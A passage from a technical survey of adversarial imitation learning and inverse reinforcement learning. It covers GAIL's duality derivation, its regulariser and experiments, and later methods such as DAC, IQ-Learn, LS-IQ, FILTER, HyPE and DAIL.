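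In the three-action example, the second stage plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$. With no penalty, the first stage therefore picks the costs $-\log0.6$, $-\log0.3$ and $-\log0.1$, which are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. The second stage then returns the expert's probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a constant to all three costs would not change these probabilities.

In a longer task, the first stage requires an inner loop. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together give the same policy as one minimisation:

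$$\tilde\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\big[\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})-H(\pi)\big],\qquad \psi^*(x)=\sup_{c}\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the *convex conjugate* of $\psi$. Its value at the difference between the two occupancy measures is the learner's excess cost minus a penalty $\psi(c)$, maximized over all cost functions $c$.

The proof has five steps:

1. Replace policies with occupancy measures. The valid ones satisfy the linear constraints from LPAL, so they form a convex set, and each belongs to exactly one policy. The problem is generally not convex in the policy's action probabilities, but expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure.
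2. Show that causal entropy, written as a function $\bar H(\rho)$ of the occupancy measure, is strictly concave.
3. Define $L(\rho,c)=\sum_{s,a}(\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a))\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)-\bar H(\rho)$. It is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$.
4. Apply a minimax theorem, which says that for such a function the order of the two optimisations does not matter: $\min_\rho\max_c L=\max_c\min_\rho L$. The left side is the single minimisation, and the right side is the first stage above.
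5. Combine the best $\rho$ from the left side with the best $c$ from the right. They form a *saddle point*, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. So $\rho$ minimises $L(\cdot,\tilde c)$, as the second stage does. Strict convexity allows only one minimiser, so both routes give the same policy.

The entropy term provides this strict convexity, so the second stage avoids the ties that can let an ordinary planner return any policy.

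### No limit and a hard limit

A constant regulariser does not restrict the cost function. Its conjugate is infinite unless the learner's and expert's occupancy measures are equal, so the learner has to match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon also derive this case as a constrained problem, in which the learner maximises entropy subject to $\rho(s,a)=\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)$ for every pair. The costs are the *Lagrange multipliers* of these constraints, which set the penalty for violating them. The older algorithms with an inner loop perform *dual ascent* by repeatedly solving the reinforcement learning problem with the current costs and then adjusting the costs slightly.

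At the other extreme, let $\psi$ be zero for costs in a chosen convex class $\mathcal C$ and infinite for all others. The opponent then never leaves the class, and the conjugate is the familiar gap:

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E).$$

With the linear classes of 2004 and 2007, this is classical apprenticeship learning plus an entropy term. Ho and Ermon use the equivalence to explain why a small class can prevent imitation. The learner behaves as if it had first summarised the expert as a single cost function in $\mathcal C$ and then derived a policy from that function. If no function in $\mathcal C$ explains the expert well, the policy won't imitate the expert well.

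Other regularisers act as a soft limit on the size of the class. The definition of the conjugate gives, for any true cost $c^*$,

$$\eta^{c^*}(\pi)-\eta^{c^*}(\pi_E)\le\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})+\psi(c^*).$$

A hard limit gives the full guarantee for costs inside the class and none for costs outside it. A soft limit gives every cost with a finite penalty a guarantee that weakens as the penalty grows.

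### Exact matching on five demonstrations

Suppose again that five demonstrations split 4, 1 and 0 among the three actions. With a constant regulariser, the learner must play them with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The first stage has no solution, because only an infinite cost would stop an entropy-seeking policy from ever taking the third action. The published version of Ho and Ermon's paper avoids this case by assuming that the expert's occupancy is positive everywhere. A finite sample from a large environment never satisfies that assumption. Exact matching also imposes one constraint per state-action pair.

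Limiting all costs to between $-1$ and 1 helps here. The entropy-regularised learner then plays the actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The worst cost function assigns $-1$ to the first action and 1 to the third, so the first is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the third. The errors relative to the true expert add up to 0.21, compared with 0.4 for exact matching. The close agreement on the third action is luck, since it depends on the scale of the costs. If costs can range from $-5$ to 5, the probability of the third action falls to about 0.00004.

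In tasks with more than one step, exact matching can also make the learner take actions the expert never took. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an expert who always takes the same action and lands in one of two states with equal probability. If the second state happens to appear more often in the demonstrations, the learner can match its frequency only by sometimes taking the other action there. Copying the expert's action would have been correct in both states.

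### The GAIL regulariser

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that still allows exact imitation but is practical in large environments. They chose

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(c)=\begin{cases}\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,g(c(s,a)) & \text{if } c<0 \text{ everywhere}\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=-x-\log(1-e^x).$$

Requiring costs to be negative excludes little, because subtracting a constant from a bounded cost changes every policy's total by the same amount. The penalty depends only on the costs of state-action pairs that the expert visits. For each of these pairs, $g$ has its minimum of 1.39 at a cost of $-0.69$. It rises to 5.0 at a cost of $-5$ and to 4.6 at $-0.01$. It grows without bound as the cost approaches zero, so the opponent incurs a large penalty for giving the expert's behaviour a cost close to the maximum.

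This particular formula makes the conjugate simple. The terms $-\rho_{\pi_E}c$ and $+\rho_{\pi_E}c$ cancel, and substituting $D=e^c$, which lies between 0 and 1, gives

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\sup_{D}\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the *logistic loss*, the standard training loss for a two-class classifier. The classifier, or *discriminator*, receives a state-action pair and outputs the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Finding the worst cost function is therefore the same as training the discriminator to minimize this loss, and the resulting cost is $\log D$.

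The best discriminator outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E})$. Putting this back into the formula gives, up to a constant shift and scaling, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the normalised occupancy measures $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})$ is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and reaches its maximum of 1.39 if they never overlap. GAIL minimises $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})-\lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda\ge0$ sets the weight of the entropy term.

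The earlier learner that plays the three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1 has no gap on the class with one basis function, but its divergence from the expert is 0.24. The best discriminator outputs 0.6 on the first action and 0.5 on the third. Its output goes to 0 on the second action, which only the expert uses. The cost of that action then goes to minus infinity, so the next policy step makes it more likely.

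A small divergence also limits how far the learner's cost can exceed the expert's. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap is at most $2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}/(1-\gamma)$ for any cost function with values in $[-1,1]$. This guarantee is loose because of the square root. With $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of 20, on a scale where total cost runs from $-100$ to 100.

Other classification losses lead to other divergences. Ho and Ermon give a construction for a family of losses, and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives a regulariser for any *f-divergence*, a measure that compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. The choice can matter in practice. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports training more than 500,000 agents and finding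 that GAIL's cost worked best with human demonstrations, while one based on a KL divergence worked best with demonstrations from trained policies. The study had human data for only two tasks.

The GAIL regulariser does not by itself solve the problem of finite data. With $\lambda=0$, the divergence from the five demonstrations is still lowest when the action probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so a policy trained with an unrestricted discriminator still matches the demonstrations exactly. With a large entropy weight of $\lambda=1$, the best policy has probabilities of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. But Ho and Ermon set $\lambda=0$ on eight of their nine tasks and tried $\lambda=0.001$ on the ninth. Even with $\lambda=0.001$, the third action in this example would have a probability of around $10^{-301}$.

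Any protection against overfitting in their experiments must therefore have come mostly from the networks and the limited training. A network of moderate size gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it cannot easily treat each demonstrated pair as a special case. Orsini and colleagues tested explicit limits on the discriminator, such as weight decay. These limits made little or no difference on four simulated walking robots, but helped on a humanoid, on tasks with a robotic hand, and especially with human demonstrations.

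### The algorithm

GAIL represents the policy and the discriminator as neural networks with parameters $\theta$ and $w$. Starting from random values, it repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on $w$ to increase the average of $\log D_w$ over the learner's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D_w)$ over the expert's.
3. Take one trust-region step on $\theta$, as in IM-TRPO, with $\log D_w(s,a)$ as the cost. If $\lambda>0$, include the gradient of the entropy term.

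GAIL differs substantially from IM-TRPO only in the second step. It moves the discriminator a little way towards the worst cost function, instead of computing that function from a formula, and then updates the policy, so there is no inner loop. The amount of computation in this step depends on the size of the network and the batch, but not directly on the size of the state space.

The name comes from generative adversarial networks. The policy plays the role of the generator, and the demonstrations are the real examples. An image generator can receive its gradient directly through the discriminator. In GAIL, the policy's actions affect the later states that the discriminator receives through an unknown environment, so the learner has to estimate the gradient from sampled trajectories.

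### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three small classic problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum called the acrobot, and driving an underpowered car up a hill) and six simulated robots. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true cost. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. All methods used the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the discriminator had the same architecture.

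The table compares GAIL with behavioural cloning on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. Each cell gives the score with the fewest demonstrations, then the score with the most. Practice steps are the state-action pairs that GAIL collected in the environment. All GAIL scores use $\lambda=0$.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Practice steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
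| Cart and pole | 1; 10 | 29; 87 | 100; 100 | 1.5 |
| Acrobot | 1; 10 | 56; 84 | 98; 97 | 1.5 |
| Mountain car | 1; 10 | 62; 76 | 97; 98 | 1.5 |
| Reacher | 4; 18 | 82; 98 | −61; 89 | 10 |
| Half-cheetah | 4; 25 | −4; 84 | 101; 108 | 25 |
| Hopper | 4; 25 | 1; 95 | 101; 100 | 25 |
| Walker | 4; 25 | 0; 24 | 73; 102 | 25 |
| Ant | 4; 25 | 39; 77 | 76; 98 | 25 |
| Humanoid | 80; 240 | 13; 59 | 107; 108 | 75 |

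GAIL reached at least 70 percent of expert performance with every dataset size on all tasks except Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target. On the humanoid, it matched the expert even with the smallest dataset, while cloning stayed below 60 percent of expert performance with the largest.

On Reacher, cloning outscored GAIL with both 4 and 18 demonstrations, even though cloning needs no practice steps. With 4 demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random actions, but an entropy weight of 0.001 raised its score from −61 to 28.

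The poor results for cloning also depend on how Ho and Ermon prepared the demonstrations. In *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022), Li, Xu and colleagues found that cloning with weight decay nearly matched the expert on several of these robots from a single complete trajectory. The robots move deterministically and start from a narrow range of states, which makes cloning easier than in a less predictable environment.

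The comparison with the linear classes tests the effect of the cost class's size more directly. Both linear baselines used the same policy network, trust-region steps and amount of practice as GAIL. On the three classic problems they usually came close to GAIL, and Abbeel and Ng's class was slightly ahead on the mountain car with one, four and ten demonstrations. But both linear classes did worse than random actions on the ant and reached little more than half the expert's score on the humanoid. With the most demonstrations, GAIL nearly matched or exceeded the expert on both tasks.

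This is good evidence that a richer class helps on harder tasks, but GAIL also replaced the linear objective with a logistic one, and exact maximisation with single gradient steps. Training a logistic classifier on the same basis functions would have separated the effects of these changes.

The scores for the five walking robots also come from the first version of the paper, for which Ho and Ermon appear to have trained only one policy for each of these tasks and dataset sizes. For the published version, they repeated the training five to seven times on every task except the humanoid and found very little variation on the simulated robots.

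The larger class did not need many demonstrations in these tests, but it needed many environment samples. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL used about as many as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost. On the humanoid, GAIL took 75 million steps to imitate 4,000 demonstrated state-action pairs. A physical robot taking 20 actions a second would need about six weeks to complete that many steps. The linear baselines received the same sample budget, so the experiments do not show how much of the sampling was due to the larger class.

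Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training significantly. When Orsini and colleagues tried this, the gain was very small in most environments. The policy usually deteriorated at first, because the untrained discriminator and value network gave it misleading updates.

### Where the proof stops applying

The duality result covers finite sets of states and actions, whereas the robots have continuous ones. Reviewers of Ho and Ermon's paper asked whether the theory carries over, and asked for clearer conditions for the duality step. Part of the argument does carry over, since *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) establishes strong duality for ordinary planning with a known cost when the spaces are closed and bounded and the model satisfies certain continuity conditions. That problem has no entropy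 term and no search over costs, so the result does not settle whether duality holds for GAIL in continuous spaces.

Continuous spaces also make an unrestricted discriminator useless on finite data. It could assign the demonstrated pairs to the expert and everything else to the learner. The divergence would then be 1.39 for every policy that spreads its actions smoothly, so the learner would have no direction in which to improve. Although the theory allows every cost function, the algorithm therefore depends on a discriminator that cannot represent all of them.

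Neural networks break the convexity that the minimax theorem requires. The average of two cost functions represented by networks generally cannot be represented by a network of the same size, and the occupancy measures that a policy network can produce generally do not form a convex set. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates Ho and Ermon's equivalence for cost and policy sets limited to what the models can express, but the original proof covers such sets only if they are convex.

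Suppose the learner in the three-action task can use only deterministic policies, and costs lie in $[-1,1]$. Minimising the worst-case gap directly selects the first action, with a gap of 0.8. Inferring a cost first gives a constant cost, with a value of 0. All three actions are equally good under that cost, so this route may give a different policy.

The proof also assumes that both sides optimise exactly. After a single gradient step, the discriminator is usually not optimal, so the policy does not follow the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. One reviewer suspected that GAIL would inherit the instability of generative adversarial networks, and that extreme values of $\log D$ would make the policy gradient very noisy. *C-GAIL* (2024) reports that adding a regulariser from control theory reduces the oscillation in scores during training and speeds up convergence.

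The argument behind IM-TRPO does not help either, because it requires bounded costs. GAIL's cost, $\log D$, has no lower bound, so no finite penalty on the size of the policy step is large enough for that proof to work.

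## Making training with neural costs cheaper, 2018–2026

GAIL has no inner loop, but it still needs tens of millions of practice steps on most simulated robots. This is partly because it trains its discriminator on trajectories from the current policy and then discards them, so every update requires new ones. GAIL also trains the policy and the discriminator against each other, so each update to one changes the problem the other has to solve, which can make training unstable. The learner searches by trial and error for low-cost behaviour, even though the demonstrations already contain examples of it.

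### Reusing old experience

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm of the same name (DAC). DAC replaces TRPO with an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from the actions of earlier policies. It stores every transition in a *replay buffer*, trains on random samples from the buffer, and recomputes the cost of each sampled transition with the latest discriminator.

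This reduced the amount of practice by a factor of about 10 on average. With four demonstrations, DAC did better than GAIL on every task within the first million steps. Replacing TRPO with PPO, a simpler related algorithm, saved less practice. In one comparison, it reduced GAIL's 25 million steps to about 10 million.

The drawback is that the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies. Suppose half the buffer comes from a policy that takes each of the three actions equally often, and half from the current policy, which already matches the expert's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best discriminator then gives the actions costs of $-0.83$, $-0.67$ and $-0.38$, which push a perfect policy to overuse the first action. Weighting each stored pair by how likely it is under the current policy would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates very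 noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the algorithm still worked well. They also added a *gradient penalty*, which discourages steep slopes in the discriminator, because a discriminator trained on stored data can easily overfit.

### What happens when an episode ends

DAC also fixes an error in how GAIL handles tasks that can finish early. Ho and Ermon could require negative costs because subtracting a constant changes every policy's total by the same amount, but this is true only if all policies act for the same length of time. Most implementations implicitly assign zero cost to everything after an episode ends. GAIL's cost, $\log D$, is always negative, so prolonging an episode lowers its total cost.

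Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. A learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator for these two behaviours gives the move from 1 to 2 a cost of $\log\frac12=-0.69$, the final move $\log\frac13=-1.10$, and the move back to 1 a cost of 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the direct route has a total cost of $-1.78$ and the loop $-2.44$, so the learner prefers the loop.

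DAC treats the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves, and lets the discriminator learn a cost for it. The expert reaches this state sooner, so it spends more discounted time there. If the discriminator trains on discounted visits that include this state, the totals in the example become $-70.0$ for the direct route and $-69.0$ for the loop, which restores the right order.

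The bias can also help. On the hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The learner scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations, which is roughly a third of the expert's score and better than cloning. Some of GAIL's success on such robots may therefore come from the sign of its costs. The same sign was harmful on tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly. Without a learned cost for the absorbing state, the learner failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, whereas DAC learned quickly.

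### One function instead of two

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the game between policy and cost by replacing both with a single function. The derivation is easier to follow with rewards, $r=-c$. It starts from the problem behind GAIL:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)r(s,a)-H(\pi)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

For a given policy and reward, the *soft Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for an action plus the discounted reward and entropy that follow. It satisfies the Bellman equation $Q=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V^\pi(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and

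$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning starts with $r$ and solves for $Q$. IQ-Learn starts with $Q$ and computes the reward that it implies:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V^\pi(s')].$$

This mapping is the *inverse soft Bellman operator*. For a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$ and vice versa, so searching over all Q-functions covers the same class as searching over all rewards.

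The substitution simplifies the learner's side of the objective. At each step, its expected reward plus entropy equals $V^\pi(s_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V^\pi(s_{t+1})]$. In the discounted sum, every term except the first cancels, leaving the average of $V^\pi(s_0)$ over starting states. Garg and colleagues also limit the regulariser to the expert's state-action pairs, $\psi(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,[r(s,a)-\phi(r(s,a))]$ with a concave function $\phi$. The objective becomes

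$$J(\pi,Q)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V^\pi(s')]\big)-\mathbb E[V^\pi(s_0)].$$

The policy now appears only through $V^\pi$, and always with a minus sign. If $\phi$ is increasing, a higher $V^\pi$ in any state can only lower $J$, so the best policy for a given $Q$ is the one that maximises $V^\pi$ everywhere. Finding it doesn't require the usual planning, because $Q$ is a free variable here and doesn't depend on the policy's later actions. $V^\pi(s)$ therefore depends only on the action probabilities in $s$, and the best choice in each state is the maximum entropy policy, $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

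Substituting this into $J$ leaves a maximisation over $Q$ alone. Garg and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is a global one. This holds when $Q$ is a table of values, but not when the maximisation is over the weights of a neural network.

IQ-Learn usually uses $\phi(x)=x-x^2/(4\alpha)$, which penalises the squares of the implied rewards. This function increases only up to $x=2\alpha$, but the optimal reward, $2\alpha(1-\rho_\pi/\rho_{\pi_E})$, never exceeds this value. With no penalty, the $V$ terms combine and $J$ reduces to the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which is the objective of behavioural cloning. The version of IQ-Learn that never interacts with the environment is therefore behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the implied rewards. The interactive version also uses the learner's own transitions from a replay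 buffer.

IQ-Learn takes fewer than 15 extra lines of code on top of a standard Q-learning program. Garg and colleagues compared it with GAIL and DAC on five simulated robots, using a single demonstration for each:

| Task | GAIL | DAC | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
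| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On three Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier imitation methods, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. It converged in about 300,000 steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning with the true reward takes over a million.

Other groups have had less success with IQ-Learn. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran Garg and colleagues' code on four simulated robots. It scored between $-0.32$ and 0.03 on the same kind of scale and, by their count, failed to beat cloning on three of the four. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the learner's actions with random ones. IQ-Learn then did worse than cloning on some tasks and trained unstably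 on others. They suspect this is because it has to model the environment's randomness implicitly. One plausible mechanism is the squared penalty, which should apply to an average over next states. A recorded transition contains only one next state, so the estimate also penalises random variation in $V(s')$.

With continuous actions, the sum in $V$ becomes an integral that the learner cannot compute exactly. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy network to approximate $\pi_Q$, so it must learn two functions instead of one. The recovered reward also depends on the environment's dynamics, which makes it hard to reuse in other environments.

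### Bounding the implied reward

IQ-Learn's optimal reward has no lower limit. If the learner often takes an action that the expert almost never takes, $\rho_\pi/\rho_{\pi_E}$ is huge and the implied reward is hugely negative. On continuous control tasks, Garg and colleagues had in practice applied the squared penalty to the learner's pairs as well as the expert's, which worked better but lacked a theoretical explanation. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, supplied one. If the penalty has weight $\kappa$ and covers both sets of pairs equally, the optimal reward is

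$$r^*(s,a)=\frac1\kappa\cdot\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

with normalised occupancy measures. It always lies between $-1/\kappa$ and $1/\kappa$. For the learner that plays the three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1, the rewards with $\kappa=1$ are $-0.2$, 1 and 0. An action that only the learner takes gets $-1$ instead of minus infinity.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also show that training $Q$ with this penalty is a least-squares problem that pulls the implied reward towards $1/\kappa$ on the expert's pairs and $-1/\kappa$ on the learner's. These targets are fixed, so the range of possible Q-values is known in advance. With $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward must lie between $-100$ and $100$. LS-IQ clips its training targets to that range, which IQ-Learn's targets often left. LS-IQ also uses the fixed rewards to calculate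 an absorbing state's value, which IQ-Learn sets to zero.

LS-IQ is stable partly because it trains the Q-value of every expert pair towards the maximum, 100 in this example, instead of estimating it from the next state. When learner and expert match, the original solution gives every pair a reward of zero, so this target introduces a bias in favour of the expert's data. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify the target only intuitively, but it improved performance significantly.

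The wider penalty also has a theoretical drawback. It depends on the learner's policy, so $\pi_Q$ is no longer the exact solution to the inner problem. Al-Hafez and colleagues derived a correction that requires another value network, but the correction made little difference in their tests. On six simulated robots with between 1 and 25 demonstrations (more on one of them), LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods. The advantage was largest when the demonstrations did not include the expert's actions. In that setting, LS-IQ trains a separate network on the learner's own experience to infer the action from two successive states.

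### Starting from the expert's states

None of these changes removes the need to explore. Ren and colleagues describe a tree-shaped task in which each action selects a branch and the cost class contains one function for each leaf, rewarding only that leaf. An algorithm that uses the demonstrations only to choose the cost may have to search the whole tree for the reward, because it doesn't use the expert's path when looking for a policy. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, but the cost class is not especially large by the usual measure, the logarithm of its size, which is only 13.9.

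Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that standard methods can require a number of interactions of order $|A|^H$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. This is the cost of reaching even half the best possible performance in the worst case. Their remedy is to start practice episodes in states from the demonstrations. One version works backwards from the end of the task:

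1. Draw a state that the expert visited at step $t$, beginning with the last step.
2. Take a random action there, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps.
3. Repeat this many times, and choose the policy for step $t$ that has the smallest worst-case gap from the expert on the resulting trajectories.
4. Move back one step and start again.

In the tree, trying both actions at each of the 20 states on the expert's path takes 40 trials. For general tasks, Swamy and colleagues prove that each step requires at most on the order of

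$$\frac{H^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal C|}{\delta}$$

interactions for a training error of $\varepsilon$, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal C|$ are the numbers of policies and cost functions considered. The size of the cost class matters only through its logarithm. Ignoring that logarithm and constant factors, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give a total of 64 million interactions for 20 steps, which is more than the number of leaves. The advantage appears in longer tasks: for 50 steps, the total is 2.5 billion, against about $10^{15}$ leaves.

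Starting the learner from the expert's states can make the final policy worse, because an early mistake may lead to a state the expert never visited, where the learner has not learned what to do. An average training error of $\bar\varepsilon$ can therefore become an imitation gap of order $\bar\varepsilon H^2$, whereas training from the normal starting states limits the growth to a factor of $H$. Swamy and colleagues show that, in the worst case, these algorithms cannot avoid the quadratic growth.

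Behavioural cloning has the same worst case, but the practice episodes still help because they show which mistakes matter. Swamy and colleagues describe an expert who walks along the middle of three rows, where only the bottom row is bad. If the learner sometimes goes down by mistake on its second move, it can learn from practice to go up on its first, which leaves room for the error. Cloning copies the expert's straight first move, so the same mistake puts the learner in the bottom row.

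Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of starting state. They started half the episodes from expert states on simulated robots, and all the episodes from expert states in a maze. FILTER outperformed both cloning and an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks. They could prove little about the mixture, because a small average error over two sets of starting states does not guarantee a small error on either. FILTER also requires placing the learner in any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is impractical for many real robots.

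### Training on the expert's data

Ren and colleagues looked for a way to use the expert's path without such resets. They observed that the learner does not need the optimal policy for each cost function, because the proof for MWAL uses optimality only to show that each policy does at least as well as the expert on the current cost. If the policies achieve this on average, and a suitable online learning rule, such as gradient steps, chooses the costs, the mixture of policies approaches or beats the expert's performance under every cost in the class.

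*Hybrid reinforcement learning* can provide such policies. Ren and colleagues' first algorithm, HyPE, trains its value network on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions, so it learns early on which states are good. Their second, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment from both sources. It then trains the policy inside that model, where starting from an expert state is easy, and needs the real environment only to collect data on how the current policy performs.

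Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on simulated robots with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions. Both approached the expert's performance much faster than GAIL-style training, FILTER or IQ-Learn, and HyPER used 150,000 steps while the other methods had a million. In a large maze, every earlier interactive method scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did not match cloning unless it could also start from expert states. HyPER needed no real resets to outperform cloning, and it matched HyPE with resets using about a tenth of the interaction. FILTER had succeeded in mazes before, but Ren and colleagues explain that its strongest results there also relied on training with expert data, which the earlier paper did not mention.

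The guarantees are weaker than those for resets. HyPE's guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the value class and the structure of the environment, and HyPER's error includes a term that grows with $H^2$ and the model's inaccuracy. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that expert data in the buffer does not solve the tree problem, because a standard algorithm still has to try every other path to learn that it has a low reward. Even so, using expert data in the buffer is easy to add to existing methods. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of an expert state, and reports significantly faster learning on simulated robots.

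### Regularisers and the shape of the reward

For methods that keep a discriminator, the remaining choices are how to regularise it and how to turn its output into a reward. Orsini and colleagues found that the benefit of explicit regularisers depends on the task. Chirra and colleagues tested several of the same regularisers on three small arcade games. The table gives average scores for GAIL and their own method, DAIL, again scaled so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1. Spectral normalisation rescales the network's weights to limit how quickly its output can change.

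| Discriminator regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL did best with no regulariser at all, so a penalty that stabilises training on one set of tasks can be harmful on another.

DAIL came from an automatic search for a better reward formula. Let $\ell=\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$, which an ideal discriminator can estimate for each state-action pair. GAIL's reward is $\log(1+e^\ell)$, and other divergences lead to other functions of $\ell$. Chirra and colleagues began with four such formulas and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. They trained 16 agents with each candidate on one arcade game and kept the formulas whose agents behaved most like the expert. The search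 tested 200 candidates in three hours, and the winner was

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\big(\tanh\ell+1\big)=\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and falls quickly for behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations. At $\ell=-2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random play, it is less than 1 percent of its value at $\ell=0$. GAIL's reward at $\ell=-2$ is 18 percent of its value at $\ell=0$, so poor actions still receive noticeable reward.

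On the game used for the search, DAIL's score was 12.5 percent higher than GAIL's, and its behaviour was 20 percent closer to the expert's by the measure that guided the search. The formula also worked well on two other arcade games and, on average, on five simulated robots, although an existing formula did better on one robot task, Reacher. Given the same 200 trials, a standard evolutionary method without a language model found a formula that did worse on six of the eight tasks.

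The new formula does not correspond to any valid divergence in the usual family, so the guarantees for those divergences do not apply to it. It is also never negative, which creates the same bias toward long episodes that DAC was designed to remove. The robot tests could not reveal this bias because every episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps.

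## When alternating gradient updates converge, 2019–2024

Starting in 2019, several groups proved that alternating gradient steps on cost and policy, which GAIL and many later methods use, converge for particular classes of costs. Ho and Ermon's duality proof does not cover these updates.

### Why taking turns can fail

Alternating steps can cycle even on a small problem. Suppose an expert takes each of two actions half the time. The cost class contains the multiples $wf$ with $|w|\le1$, where $f$ equals 1 on the first action and 0 on the second. If the learner takes the first action with probability $p$, its excess cost is $w(p-0.5)$. The cost step raises $w$ while $p$ is above 0.5, and the policy step lowers $p$ while $w$ is positive.

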